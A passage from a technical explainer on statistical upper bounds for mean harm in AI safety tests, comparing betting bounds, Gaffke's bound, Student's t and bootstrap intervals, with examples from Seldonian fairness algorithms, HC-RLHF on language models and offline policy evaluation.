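Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas compared two-sided 99% intervals on nine distributions, three of them with very low variance, for sample sizes up to a million. For each distribution and sample size, they simulated 120 data sets for sizes up to 1,000, 60 for larger sizes up to 10,000, and 30 beyond that. Each method had a deterministic version and one with a random draw at the end.

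At a million observations, the deterministic GE-betting interval was within 0.81% of the normal width for all nine distributions, and the randomised one was within 0.11%. STaR-Bets remained wider. Against Gaffke's interval the results were mixed:

- For the six distributions with ordinary variance, deterministic GE-betting was often wider than Gaffke's interval in smaller samples and almost identical in large ones.
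- For the three low-variance distributions, where the comparison began at 1,000 observations, it was generally narrower.
- Randomised GE-betting was narrower than both versions of Gaffke's interval at most sample sizes. The exceptions were mainly small samples, above all for yes-or-no data with a rate of 10%.

That last distribution most resembles a typical safety test. A tester with independent yes-or-no data therefore has no reason to prefer betting to the exact binomial test, which gives the same result as Gaffke's bound. When harm is graded, its variance is low, and there are a thousand or more observations, GE-betting may need somewhat less data. Its main advantage over Gaffke's bound is that it does not require independence.

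### One planned sample size or all of them

A bound for one planned sample size is correct with probability 1 − δ at that size. A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Betting produces one because, by Ville's inequality, the largest θ against which the gambler's wealth has not yet reached 1/δ is a valid bound after every observation. The tester can therefore look at the safety data repeatedly and stop at any time without invalidating the bound.

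A gambler who sets stakes for 600 observations has a valid bound after 100, but a wide one. After 600, the gambler can't recalculate the past stakes for a plan of 800, because that would mean changing bets after seeing the outcomes. For confidence sequences, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas replace the planned sample size m in their stake with i · ln(i + 1), where i is the current round, so that the stakes decline slowly and the game can go on indefinitely. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas divide the initial wealth among several accounts, each aimed at a different sample size.

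A confidence sequence is wider than a bound computed at one planned sample size. The margin at a planned sample size m shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, but a confidence sequence's margin can't shrink faster than sqrt(ln(ln m) / m). Because ln(ln m) grows so slowly, the constants matter more in practice. When Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas drew records without replacement from populations of 1,000, their 95% confidence sequence was about 1.5 to 1.7 times as wide as the normal interval for the six distributions with ordinary variance. Matching the normal interval's width would take roughly 2.3 to 2.9 times as much data. In a separate simulation with up to 10,000 independent observations, their sequence ended up 15% to 28% narrower than the best earlier ones for the same six distributions.

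### What the game assumes

As with Hoeffding's bound, the tester must know the range of possible harm in advance, because it determines the maximum stake. If harm could exceed the assumed upper limit, the wealth could become negative and Markov's inequality would no longer apply.

The second assumption is that every observation has the same expected harm, given all earlier ones. The variance and shape of the distribution may change over time and may depend on earlier results.

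An expected harm that changes during the test can cause a false pass. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of malignant tumours at one hospital and 11% at another, and the tester enters 100 scans from the first hospital before 100 from the second. The average miss rate is 6%, so the classifier should fail at a 5% limit. But a gambler who always bets the maximum reaches 20, enough for a pass, if the first 59 scans are harmless, which happens 55% of the time at the first hospital. Drawing scans at random from the combined records prevents this, as it does for Gaffke's bound.

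### Dependence on order and on chance

Unlike most other bounds in use, a betting bound usually depends on the order of the data. For example, a gambler might plan for 100 observations at the 5% limit and use the stakes of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas without their lower cap. A complete harm on the first scan would leave the gambler with 53% of the wealth, but a complete harm on the tenth scan, after nine harmless ones, would leave nothing, and the candidate could no longer pass.

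Two testers with the same records can therefore reach different conclusions. The tester has to fix the order before the test, because the false-pass probability can exceed δ if a developer reshuffles the records until the candidate passes. For independent data, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest playing the game on many random orderings and averaging the final wealth. The average is still an e-value, so Markov's inequality applies, but the bound is valid only at the planned sample size. In their experience with a related interval, averaging did not change its width.

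In some versions, the tester also draws a random number U after the last round, uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently of the data. The candidate passes if the wealth is at least U/δ. For a given wealth W, this happens with probability δW or 1, whichever is smaller. When the true mean is at or above the limit, the expected wealth is at most 1, so the probability of a false pass is still at most δ.

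The random draw helps most in small samples, where the wealth often ends between 0 and 1/δ. Like randomising Gaffke's test, it would let a candidate with no safety data pass 5% of the time. The deterministic version of GE-betting avoids this drawback and is almost as narrow in large samples.

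## When can a Student-t bound be trusted?

Gaffke's bound and the betting bounds allow for severe harm that could have occurred but is missing from the sample. Student's t makes no such allowance, which is why it is often much narrower. Its upper bound is

sample mean + t(1 − δ, m − 1) · σ̂ / √m,

where σ̂ is the sample standard deviation and t(1 − δ, m − 1) is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. At δ = 0.05, this quantile is 1.83 for 10 observations and 1.67 for 60, and it approaches the normal quantile, 1.645, as the sample grows. The formula does not contain the range of the harm measure, so a tester can use it without knowing how bad a single case can be. The tutorial by UMass builds its safety test on this bound.

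### Normal data and nearly normal means

William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness, published the distribution in 1908 under the name "Student". Suppose the observations are independent and come from one normal distribution with mean μ. The sample mean and the sample standard deviation are then independent of each other, and the ratio

T = √m · (sample mean − μ) / σ̂

has a distribution that depends only on m. The bound falls below μ exactly when T is less than −t(1 − δ, m − 1), which happens with probability δ. For normal data, the coverage is therefore exactly 1 − δ, even with two observations. The larger quantile in small samples makes up for the error in σ̂.

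A harm measure between 0 and 1 is never exactly normal, because a normal variable has no upper or lower limit. The tester therefore has to rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the mean of many independent observations is close to normal whatever their distribution. The number of observations needed depends on that distribution. Phan and colleagues mention a common rule of more than 30, but they give an example with log-normal data in which the distribution of the sample mean is still visibly skewed with 80 observations.

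### How fast the error shrinks

The Berry-Esseen theorem, which Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen proved independently in the early 1940s, limits the distance from the normal distribution. Let σ be the true standard deviation and ρ the expected value of |Z − μ|³. For every x,

|Pr(√m · (sample mean − μ)/σ ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ C · ρ / (σ³ · √m),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and the constant C can be 0.48. The error therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, so halving the limit takes four times as much data.

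The theorem is too coarse to justify a safety test. For a harm indicator with a rate of 5%, ρ/σ³ is 4.15. With 60 observations, the theorem guarantees only that the normal probabilities are within 26 percentage points of the true ones, and reducing this margin to one point takes about 40,000 observations. The theorem also uses the true σ, which the tester does not know. Bentkus and Friedrich Götze proved a version for Student's statistic in 1996, and its error bound depends on m in the same way.

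The Berry-Esseen theorem also leaves open whether the bound is too high or too low. The leading correction term answers this. Let γ be the skewness of the harm measure, the expected value of (Z − μ)³ divided by σ³. It is positive when most values are low and a few are very high. To a first approximation,

Pr(bound < μ) ≈ δ + γ · (2z² + 1) · φ(z) / (6√m),

where z is the 1 − δ quantile of the normal distribution and φ its density. At δ = 0.05, this is 0.05 + 0.11 · γ/√m. Rare, large harms make γ positive, so the bound is too low more often than δ permits.

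The problem comes from estimating the standard deviation. A sample that misses the severe cases has both a low mean and a low σ̂, so the margin is narrowest when it needs to be wide. If the tester knew σ, the correction term would have the opposite sign, and the same skewness would make the bound slightly too cautious.

The formula also shows that the rule of 30 observations is roughly right only when skewness is mild. Keeping the excess error to one percentage point at δ = 0.05 takes about 121 · γ² observations, which is 30 for a skewness of 0.5 and about 490 for a skewness of 2. A harm indicator has a skewness of 4.1 when harm occurs in 5% of cases and 9.8 when it occurs in 1%, so it needs about 2,100 and 11,800 observations, respectively. Estimating γ from the data and correcting for it does not solve the problem, because a sample that contains no severe harm also shows little skewness.

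### The running example

With 60 yes-or-no observations and one harm, the sample mean is 1.67% and σ̂/√m is also 1.67%. The t bound is 4.45%, which is below the 5% limit on harm, so the candidate passes. With two harms the bound is 7.2%, and the candidate fails. A classifier with a true harm rate of exactly 5% produces no harm in 60 observations with probability 4.6% and one harm with probability 14.5%. It therefore passes about 19% of the time, although the user agreed to at most a 5% chance of passing such a classifier.

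The table compares the t test with the exact binomial test at other sample sizes. The last column gives the probability that a classifier whose harm rate equals the limit passes the t test.

| Observations | Harms allowed, t | Harms allowed, exact test | False-pass probability, t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | cannot pass | 36% |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 19% |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 12% |
| 200 | 6 | 4 | 12% |
| 600 | 22 | 20 | 7.5% |
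| 1,665 | 69 | 68 | 5.8% |

The skewness formula predicts 10.9% for 60 observations, 6.9% for 600 and 6.1% for 1,665. The prediction for 60 observations is much too low, because a 5% harm rate produces only three harms on average in a sample that small. The actual probability also jumps because harms are counted in whole numbers. It rises from 6.6% with 53 observations, where the test allows no harms, to 24% with 54, where it allows one.

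When the sample contains no harm, σ̂ and the bound are both zero, whatever the sample size. A candidate could therefore pass after two harmless observations, and a classifier with a 5% harm rate would do so 90% of the time. A smaller δ does not help, because the quantile is still multiplied by zero. A minimum sample size would help, but it would have to be 59 to keep that classifier's chance of passing on a harmless sample below 5%, and the exact test already requires 59 observations.

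With one recorded harm, a candidate passes the t test with 54 observations and the exact test with 93. For yes-or-no harm at this sample size, the t test needs less data only because its risk of a false pass is higher. The exact test would also pass the candidate with 54 observations if the user set δ to 0.241. With more than a thousand observations, both the excess risk and the saving in data are small.

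### Rare severe harm in graded data

The problem can be harder to notice when harm is graded, because σ̂ is not zero and nothing in the data looks unusual. If half the scans in a sample have a miss of 1% and the other half a miss of 7%, the tumour-outlining model passes the t test at the 5% limit with 28 scans, but needs 302 to pass with Gaffke's bound.

A similar model that also misses an entire tumour in 1.05% of cases has a mean harm of just over 5% and should fail. With 28 scans, it passes the t test about 43% of the time. With 100 scans, well above the rule of 30, it still passes about 33% of the time.

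Reweighted data can cause the same problem. When a developer tests a new decision policy on records from an old one, *importance sampling* weights each record by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to make the recorded decision. A few records can get very large weights, and a harmful record with such a weight acts like a rare severe harm. Phan and colleagues point out that the mean of such weighted data stays skewed in samples much larger than 30.

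### Hoeffding and Student's t on simulated job applicants

Philip Thomas found in 2015 that reinforcement-learning algorithms using Student's t could return solutions from relatively little data, while those using guaranteed bounds often needed a great deal. In their 2017 paper, Thomas and colleagues cited this result and compared t with Hoeffding's inequality in a simulation of job applications. They generated applicants from two groups of equal size, with normally distributed aptitudes that averaged 1 in one group and −1 in the other. The algorithm had to fit a straight line to predict aptitude from a noisy résumé score. They measured unfairness as the difference between the groups' mean prediction errors. The limit was 0.1 in either direction, with δ = 0.05, but an ordinary least-squares line favoured the second group by 0.67 on average.

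*Non-discriminatory linear regression* (NDLR) uses Hoeffding's inequality in the safety test, while its quasi-Seldonian variant, QNDLR, uses Student's t. Both pair each applicant from one group with an applicant from the other and take the difference of the two prediction errors as one observation. Since the unfairness may favor either group, each algorithm computes two upper bounds, each at error level δ/2.

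In the 2017 paper, NDLR needed about 500,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time, and QNDLR needed about 1,500. Across 2,000 trials, NDLR never returned a line that exceeded the limit, and QNDLR did so less than 5% of the time. The 2019 supplement by Thomas and colleagues, which averages over 200 trials of the same problem, gives about 300,000 applicants for NDLR and 10,000 for QNDLR. By these figures NDLR needs about 30 times as many applicants as QNDLR, compared with more than 300 times as many in the 2017 paper.

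The later figure for QNDLR is more plausible. Of 1,500 applicants, the algorithm puts 1,200 into the safety data, which makes about 600 pairs. For a line that treats both groups equally, each difference has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the t margin would be about 0.113, which is above the limit of 0.1. With 10,000 applicants, the margin is about 0.044. Part of the change for NDLR may come from the candidate search, because the 2019 version no longer widens the predicted Hoeffding margin by a factor of √2.

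Most of the gap between the two algorithms comes from the range. Aptitudes in the simulation mostly lie between −3 and 3. If predictions do too, prediction errors lie between −6 and 6, and the difference between two errors has a range of 24, which is 17 times its standard deviation. A range of 24 also fits the 2019 result, since it gives a Hoeffding margin of 0.094 with 300,000 applicants. The next table shows how many pairs each bound needs for a margin of 0.1.

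| Bound | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | about 106,000 |
| Maurer-Pontil | about 5,600 |
| Student's t | about 770 |

Hoeffding's bound needs 138 times as many pairs as the Student-t bound. A factor of 72 is due to Hoeffding's inequality allowing for a standard deviation of 12, half the range, when the actual value is 1.41. If the data had the largest possible variance, Hoeffding's bound would need only 1.9 times as many pairs. Maurer and Pontil's bound, which also has a guarantee for data in a known range, avoids most of the excess. Comparing the Student-t bound with Hoeffding's alone therefore greatly exaggerates how many extra pairs a guarantee requires.

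The simulation is also the best possible case for the t bound. Aptitudes and résumé scores are normal within each group, so for any fixed line the difference between two prediction errors is exactly normal. Student's theorem guarantees the coverage in that case, so QNDLR's low error rate is not evidence that the t bound is reliable when harm is skewed. Hoeffding's assumption failed here because normal data have no finite range. About 2% of the simulated aptitudes lie outside the interval from −3 to 3.

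### Real students and simulated patients

In a second study, Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict grade averages in the first three semesters from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) overpredicted men's grades relative to women's by 0.27 to 0.28 points on a four-point scale. QNDLR, with a limit of 0.05, reduced the difference to 0.03, but its predictions were slightly less accurate.

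The study trained each method 43,303 times, leaving out one student each time, and QNDLR returned a solution every time. These runs share almost all their data, so they amount to little more than one trial and cannot show how often the test is wrong. There is still good reason to trust the Student-t bound here, because the safety data contain thousands of pairs and subtracting one group's errors from the other's cancels much of their skewness. No model could have passed the test with Hoeffding's bound. With at most 17,300 pairs and a range of 16, that bound's margin is at least 0.165, more than three times the limit.

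In the *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, using five definitions of fairness and 250 trials. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five definitions. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, the two fairness methods run for comparison, each violated at least one.

The diabetes algorithm also used a Student-t bound, on data from importance sampling. In the 2017 simulations, Thomas and colleagues reduced the variance of the weighted data with an approximate model of the patient. Without that step, the algorithm sometimes made low blood sugar more common, but with a probability well below 5%. This is some evidence that the t bound can work on skewed data. However, the algorithm compared 27 alternatives to the existing treatment and divided δ by 28 to allow for repeated testing, so each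 bound had an error level of 0.18%, which left a wide margin below 5%. All the data also came from one simulated patient.

### Testing a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the t test to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, uses human comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which scores harmfulness. It then trains the language model to earn a high reward while keeping the cost low. For the safety test, the trained language model answers held-out prompts and the cost model scores each answer. The language model passes if the t upper bound on the mean cost is at or below a threshold.

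As in other Seldonian algorithms, the training step is designed to produce a candidate that will pass the safety test. It constrains the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs. That multiple combines four times the t margin factor for the current training batch with twice the factor for the safety data.

The group tested how often the method returns an unsafe model, with a threshold of 0 and δ = 0.1. They trained Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of their three models, in 30 trials on resampled data sets of 1,000 prompts. None of the resulting models was unsafe on a large held-out data set. If the trials were independent, the failure rate would be below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the permitted 10%. But every candidate was safe and passed the safety test, so the test never had to reject anything. The result therefore supports the cautious training step but provides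 almost no evidence about the coverage of the t bound.

In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama3.2-3B on 72,000 prompts, kept 4,000 for the safety test and tried five thresholds from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF produced a safe model at all five. Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a safety test, failed at the two strictest, −9 and −12. There was only one trial per threshold.

With 4,000 observations, the Student-t bound should be fairly accurate unless the costs are extremely skewed. At δ = 0.1, a skewness of 5 would add about one percentage point to the error. The proof of HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes normality and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The paper notes that Hoeffding's inequality could replace t if the costs were bounded.

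A larger uncertainty is what the cost means. The cost model learns only from differences between two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all its scores would fit the training data equally well. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, but HC-RLHF omits these terms, so a mean cost below zero has no fixed meaning. Many harmless answers can also offset a few very harmful ones in the mean. If people or a classifier labelled each answer as harmful or not, the developer could set a limit on the share of harmful answers and check it with the exact binomial test. The choice of bound would matter in a small evaluation. With 2 harmful answers in 100, the t bound is 4.3% and the exact bound is 6.2%.

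### The defence of quasi-Seldonian algorithms

The *Science* paper describes quasi-Seldonian algorithms as resting on "reasonable but false assumptions". Thomas and colleagues had defended them in 2017, mainly on practical grounds. A guaranteed bound may need more data than anyone can collect, but they argued that a lack of data does not justify returning to methods without any safety guarantee, and that an approximate bound still gives the user a useful idea of the risk. They also noted that t-tests and bootstrap intervals are common in the sciences, including high-risk medical research. They asked designers to state an algorithm's false assumptions clearly, since users may not know them, and to aim for an error probability of at most about δ on most problems.

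The use of t-tests in medicine is weaker support for using them in safety tests than it seems. A t-test suits an average such as blood pressure, which varies moderately from patient to patient. Safety tests for rare harm resemble a trial with no recorded side effects, where a t-test is unsuitable because its bound on the rate of side effects would be zero.

Telling users that the test assumes an approximately normal sample mean also does little to help them, because the framework was meant for people who are experts in their own fields but not in statistics. Even a statistician cannot check this assumption from the data if the sample is missing the cases that would refute it. It would be more useful for a designer to report how often a harmful model passes the test in simulations where harm is rare but severe.

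The practical argument is weaker now than in 2017 because better bounds with guarantees are available. Gaffke's bound and GE-betting both approach the width of the t bound in large samples, so a developer with plenty of data loses little by using them. In small samples the t bound can be far narrower, as with the outlining model, for which 28 scans were enough, but a test that uses it then also passes harmful models far more often than δ allows. The practical argument still holds for harm measures without a known upper limit, such as HC-RLHF's costs, because Gaffke's bound and the betting bounds above cannot be used on them without further assumptions.

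## Does the bootstrap do better than Student's t?

Student's t is inaccurate on skewed harm because it takes the shape of the sampling error from the normal distribution. The *bootstrap*, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates that shape from the safety data. It treats the data as the whole population, draws new samples from them, and records how much the sample means vary. In large samples, this can correct most of the error due to skewness. Like t, however, the bootstrap doesn't account for harm that is missing from the data.

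### Resampling the safety data

The simplest version, the *percentile bootstrap*, has three steps:

1. Draw m observations at random from the m safety observations, with replacement, so that some records appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the mean of this resample.
3. Repeat both steps many times, often 2,000, and take the 1 − δ quantile of the resampled means as the upper bound.

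For the five scans with misses of 0%, 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%, the percentile bound at δ = 0.05 is 20%. Student's t gives 24.4% and Gaffke's bound gives 52.1%. The percentile bound is lower than Student's t here because it doesn't correct for the error in σ̂ in small samples, as Student's t does by using a larger quantile.

In larger samples, skewness matters more. With skewness γ, an upper bound has roughly the right coverage if its margin is

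(σ̂/√m) · (z + γ · (2z² + 1) / (6√m)),

where z is the 1 − δ quantile of the normal distribution. Student's t leaves out the term with γ. The percentile bootstrap includes a term of the right form, because the resampled means are skewed too, but with z² − 1 in place of 2z² + 1. At δ = 0.05 this removes only about a quarter of the excess error of t.

### Two ways to correct for skewness

The *bootstrap t* resamples the t statistic instead of the mean. For each resample it computes

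T* = √m · (resample mean − sample mean) / σ̂*,

where σ̂* is the standard deviation of the resample. The upper bound is the sample mean minus σ̂/√m times the δ quantile of T*. This quantile is negative, so the margin is positive. A resample that happens to omit the severe cases has both a low mean and a low σ̂*, which makes T* strongly negative and widens the margin. The method therefore reproduces the very mechanism that makes an ordinary t bound too low.

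The *bias-corrected and accelerated* bootstrap, or BCa, keeps the resampled means but reads off a different quantile. *Bootstrap confidence intervals* (2024) describes its two adjustments as corrections for bias and skewness. In place of the 1 − δ quantile, BCa uses the quantile at level

Φ(z0 + (z0 + z) / (1 − a · (z0 + z))).

The bias correction z0 is Φ⁻¹ of the share of resampled means that lie below the sample mean. When harm is mostly low and occasionally severe, more than half of samples have a mean below the true mean. Similarly, more than half of the resampled means lie below the sample mean, so z0 is positive and raises the bound.

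The acceleration a is the sample skewness divided by 6√m. It accounts for a standard error that grows with the true mean. This happens when harm is rare: if the true rate is higher than the observed one, the standard error is also larger than estimated. For 100 observations with a skewness of 2, the bias correction and the acceleration are both about 0.033, and BCa uses the 96.5% quantile instead of the 95% quantile.

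When z0 and a are small, the formula adds about 2z0 + az² to z. Both z0 and a are close to γ/(6√m), so the addition is about γ · (z² + 2)/(6√m), which is the amount the percentile margin lacks. The sample skewness has an error of order 1/√m, and the correction multiplies it by another 1/√m, so the remaining error is of order 1/m. The bootstrap t reaches the same rate. The one-sided error of Student's t shrinks only like 1/√m because t has no skewness term.

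Owen (2025) points out in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* that the standard theory for the faster rate excludes data whose values all lie on a regular grid, such as counts. It therefore excludes a harm indicator, which takes only the values 0 and 1.

### Yes-or-no harm

With one harm in 60 observations, the number of harms in a resample is binomial with a rate of 1/60. A resample contains two harms or fewer with probability 92.1% and three or fewer with probability 98.2%. The percentile bound is therefore 3/60, which equals the 5% limit, so the candidate passes. A classifier with a true harm rate of 5% passes in about 19% of runs, as it does with Student's t.

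BCa does better here, but its result depends on how the program computes z0. Many resamples have exactly the same mean as the sample. If each of these ties counts as half a resample below the sample mean, the BCa bound for one harm in 60 is 4/60, or 6.7%, and the candidate fails. If ties do not count as below the sample mean, the bound is 2/60, or 3.3%, and the candidate passes.

For each test, the table gives the number of harms allowed at the 5% limit, followed by the probability that a classifier with a harm rate of exactly 5% passes. BCa counts ties as half. The resampling probabilities have no simulation error.

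| Observations | Student's t and percentile | BCa | Exact binomial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 (19%) | 0 (4.6%) | 0 (4.6%) |
| 100 | 2 (12%) | 1 (3.7%) | 1 (3.7%) |
| 200 | 6 (12%) | 5 (6.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |
| 600 | 22 (7.5%) | 21 (5.0%) | 20 (3.2%) |

BCa comes close to the exact test, which has a guarantee and needs no resampling. The percentile bootstrap does no better than Student's t at any of these sizes.

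The bootstrap t can give an infinite bound on such data. With one recorded harm, about 37% of resamples contain no harm, whatever the sample size. Their standard deviation is zero and their T* is minus infinity, so the bound is infinite and the candidate can never pass. The same happens with two harms. With three, the share of resamples with no harm falls just below 5%, and the candidate can pass with 129 observations. Even then, a run with 2,000 resamples gives an infinite bound about a third of the time, because the simulated share often exceeds 5%.

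Owen avoids infinite bounds by giving every observation a random positive weight from a scaled beta distribution, so that no observation drops out. With these weights, a candidate with one harm would need roughly 270 observations to pass, compared with 93 for the exact test.

If the sample contains no harm, neither does any resample. The percentile bound is then zero. BCa and the bootstrap t are undefined, but the usual convention is to set them to the sample mean, which is also zero. Every version therefore passes the candidate however small the sample, as Student's t does.

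### Why no bootstrap covers every distribution

*Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) uses this weakness to show that bootstrap intervals have no guaranteed coverage. For any sample size, a harm can be so rare that almost no sample contains it. With 60 observations and a harm rate of 0.01%, for example, 99.4% of samples contain no harm. The bound is then zero, below the true mean, so its coverage is at most 0.6%. A rarer harm brings the coverage closer to zero.

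This does not contradict the fast error rates of BCa and the bootstrap t. Those rates hold for each distribution separately, and no single sample size is large enough for them to take effect for every distribution.

A classifier with a 0.01% harm rate would rightly pass a 5% limit, so the low coverage does no damage in that example. When harm is graded, however, a similar example produces false passes. Suppose a model misses 4.9% of each tumour, except in 0.11% of cases, where it misses the whole tumour. Its mean harm is just over the 5% limit. In 52% of samples of 600 scans, every miss is 4.9%, and every version of the bootstrap then gives a bound of 4.9%. With Gaffke's bound, the model would need 2,848 such scans to pass.

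The same problem affects the outlining model that misses an entire tumour in 1.05% of cases. With 28 scans, the percentile test passes it about 43% of the time, as the t test does. BCa and the bootstrap t are no better, because a sample without a complete miss has almost no skewness for them to correct.

### Small samples of skewed data

Even when the sample shows the skewness, an error that shrinks faster as the sample grows does not guarantee good coverage in small samples. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) makes this point and rates the percentile interval as poor in small samples.

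Owen compared two-sided 95% intervals on 10,000 samples of ten exponential observations, which have a skewness of 2. BCa covered the true mean 87.7% of the time, Student's t 90.0% and the bootstrap t 94.2%, but the bootstrap t intervals were 41% longer than those of t. On such data, most intervals that miss the mean do so because their upper end is too low, which is the error that causes false passes. BCa undercovered in every setting Owen tried, with samples of 2 to 20, and Owen advises against it for the mean of a small sample. One reason is that a BCa bound, like a percentile bound, can never exceed the largest observation.

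On nearly symmetric data, the bootstrap can do worse than Student's t. Owen describes a 2023 study in which L'Ecuyer and colleagues compared methods on 2,400 simulation tasks. A method failed a task if its 95% intervals covered the true value fewer than 927 times out of 1,000. The percentile bootstrap failed 1,698 tasks, the bootstrap t failed 81, and Student's t failed 3.

### A comparison on decision policies

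The evidence that made BCa attractive for safety tests comes from reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used importance weights to test new policies on records of older ones. Its algorithm returned a policy only if a 95% lower confidence bound on that policy's average reward was at least the estimated performance of the initial policy. The algorithm used one-fifth of the records to search for a candidate and the rest to test it.

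They compared three bounds: a guaranteed concentration inequality that cuts off very large values, Student's t, and BCa with 2,000 resamples. There were three tasks:

- a grid of 4 by 4 squares that an agent has to cross
- Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to climb a hill
- the choice of advertisements for website visitors, based on data from a Fortune 20 company

On Mountain Car, the BCa bootstrap needed less data than Student's t to improve the policy, and t needed less than the concentration inequality. The experiment consisted of 100 trials each with 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 *trajectories*, the records of complete attempts. With 50 trajectories, the concentration inequality never allowed a change of policy. It produced an improvement with 900, or with 400 when the search used cross-validation to avoid overfitting. With 5,000, all three methods led to an optimal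 policy. In a version that collects data with each improved policy in turn, BCa allowed improvements after as few as 50 trajectories.

No method returned a worse policy in the grid or advertising tasks, and on Mountain Car the error rate stayed below 0.6%, under the permitted 5%. These rates are weak evidence about coverage. An error can occur only when the candidate policy is worse than the initial one, and a search that starts from a policy with much room for improvement probably proposes few such candidates. The advertising results also come from only ten trials.

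BCa needed less data than t in these experiments, but it needs more when the test puts an upper bound on harm. Rewards with importance weights are mostly low and occasionally very high, and a lower bound is still safe when the sample misses the high ones. Skewness therefore made t's lower bound lower than necessary, and BCa saved data by correcting for it. In a test of harm, rare severe cases make t's upper bound too low. BCa raises the bound to correct for this, so the test needs more data.

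In a simulation in the same paper, Thomas and colleagues computed lower bounds for a gamma distribution with a skewness of 1.41. The t bound was too cautious with small samples, and its error rate approached the permitted 5% as the sample grew. BCa's error rate stayed near 5% from 20 observations to 2,000. By the skewness formula, the error rate of t with 20 observations is roughly 1.5% for a lower bound but 8.5% for an upper bound on the same data. Thomas (2015) ran a larger version of the simulation, with a million trials, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning* and found that BCa's error rate was slightly above 5%.

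### Later uses

RobinHood is a Seldonian algorithm from 2019 that learns fair decision rules from logged decisions. It used bootstrap intervals in an experiment on tutoring. Participants learned an invented mathematical operation from one of several tutorials and answered ten questions. One tutorial gave men the correct definition and women a wrong one. The data covered 2,581 people, of whom about 1,240 were in the safety data. Most of RobinHood's other experiments used Hoeffding's inequality or Student's t, so the results do not isolate the effect of the bootstrap.

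In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2021) also used Mountain Car, to test policies learned entirely from another controller's records. In each of up to ten rounds, they used 20 new trajectories for training and 280 for the safety test. The test used bootstrap lower bounds for three estimates of a policy's performance. With weighted importance sampling, it never detected that a new policy was better than the old controller. With a simulated model of the task, or with a *doubly robust* estimate that combines such a model with importance weights, it detected the improvement by the fourth round for one of the learning methods. The choice of estimate therefore mattered a great deal even with the same kind of bound. The paper's curves average 40 runs and show how tight the bounds were, but not how often a single bound was wrong.

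These examples are several years old, and the 2025 language-model test by Chittepu and colleagues used Student's t instead. *SAHOO* (2026) applies the percentile bootstrap to AI systems that improve themselves, to put a 95% interval around a composite score for how far a system has drifted. That interval describes uncertainty about the score and is not a safety test on mean harm.

### When resampling is worth its cost

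The bootstrap needs independent observations, just as t does. With several scans per patient, the tester would have to resample whole patients.

The bootstrap also requires a statistic that varies smoothly with the data, such as a mean. A maximum does not qualify. About 63% of resamples contain the largest observation, so the resampled maximum usually equals the observed one and gives no indication of how much worse an unseen case might be. Finally, the sample must contain enough severe cases to represent the tail of the distribution.

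For the mean of a harm measure with a known range, there is little reason to accept these conditions, since guaranteed bounds become about as narrow as bootstrap bounds in large samples. The exact binomial test gives a guaranteed bound for yes-or-no harm, and Gaffke's bound has been guaranteed for graded harm since Vlassis and Thomas proved its coverage in 2026. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities with no simple bound. For example, weighted importance sampling divides a weighted sum by the sum of the weights, and Thomas recommends BCa for it when an approximate bound is acceptable. The tester only has to recompute the whole estimate on each resample.

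Some ratios do not need this. Suppose the limit is that a model may miss at most 5% of the total tumour area over all patients. The mean missed area divided by the mean tumour area is at most 5% exactly when the mean of

missed area − 0.05 · tumour area

is at most zero. If the largest possible tumour area is known, the tester can apply a guaranteed bound to this difference. RobinHood offers another route for more complicated expressions. It bounds each part separately, shares δ among the parts and combines the results by interval arithmetic. This keeps the guarantee if the separate bounds have one, but the combined bound can be wide.

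The bootstrap also takes more computing time. Each bound requires recomputing the estimate on around 2,000 resamples, and an algorithm that predicts the test's result during its search repeats this for every candidate. Radi and colleagues used only 224 resamples for the doubly robust estimate because it took so much computation. With fewer resamples, the estimated quantile is less precise, so a candidate near the limit may pass in one run and fail in the next on the same data.

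## What if harm has no known upper limit?

All the guaranteed bounds so far use b, the largest harm a single case can cause. For some harms, nobody knows b. A financial loss can exceed every earlier one, and a learned harm score may have no maximum. In other cases b is known but very large, especially when a developer tests a new decision policy on records from an old one.

### A harm that no sample shows

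Suppose a trading model loses nothing in 99.99% of cases and 100,000 euros in the rest. Its mean loss is 10 euros per case, twice the permitted mean of, say, 5 euros. A sample of 600 cases has a 94% chance of containing no loss, and would then look the same as data from a harmless model. Collecting more data would not solve the problem, because the loss could also be a thousand times rarer and a thousand times larger, with the same mean.

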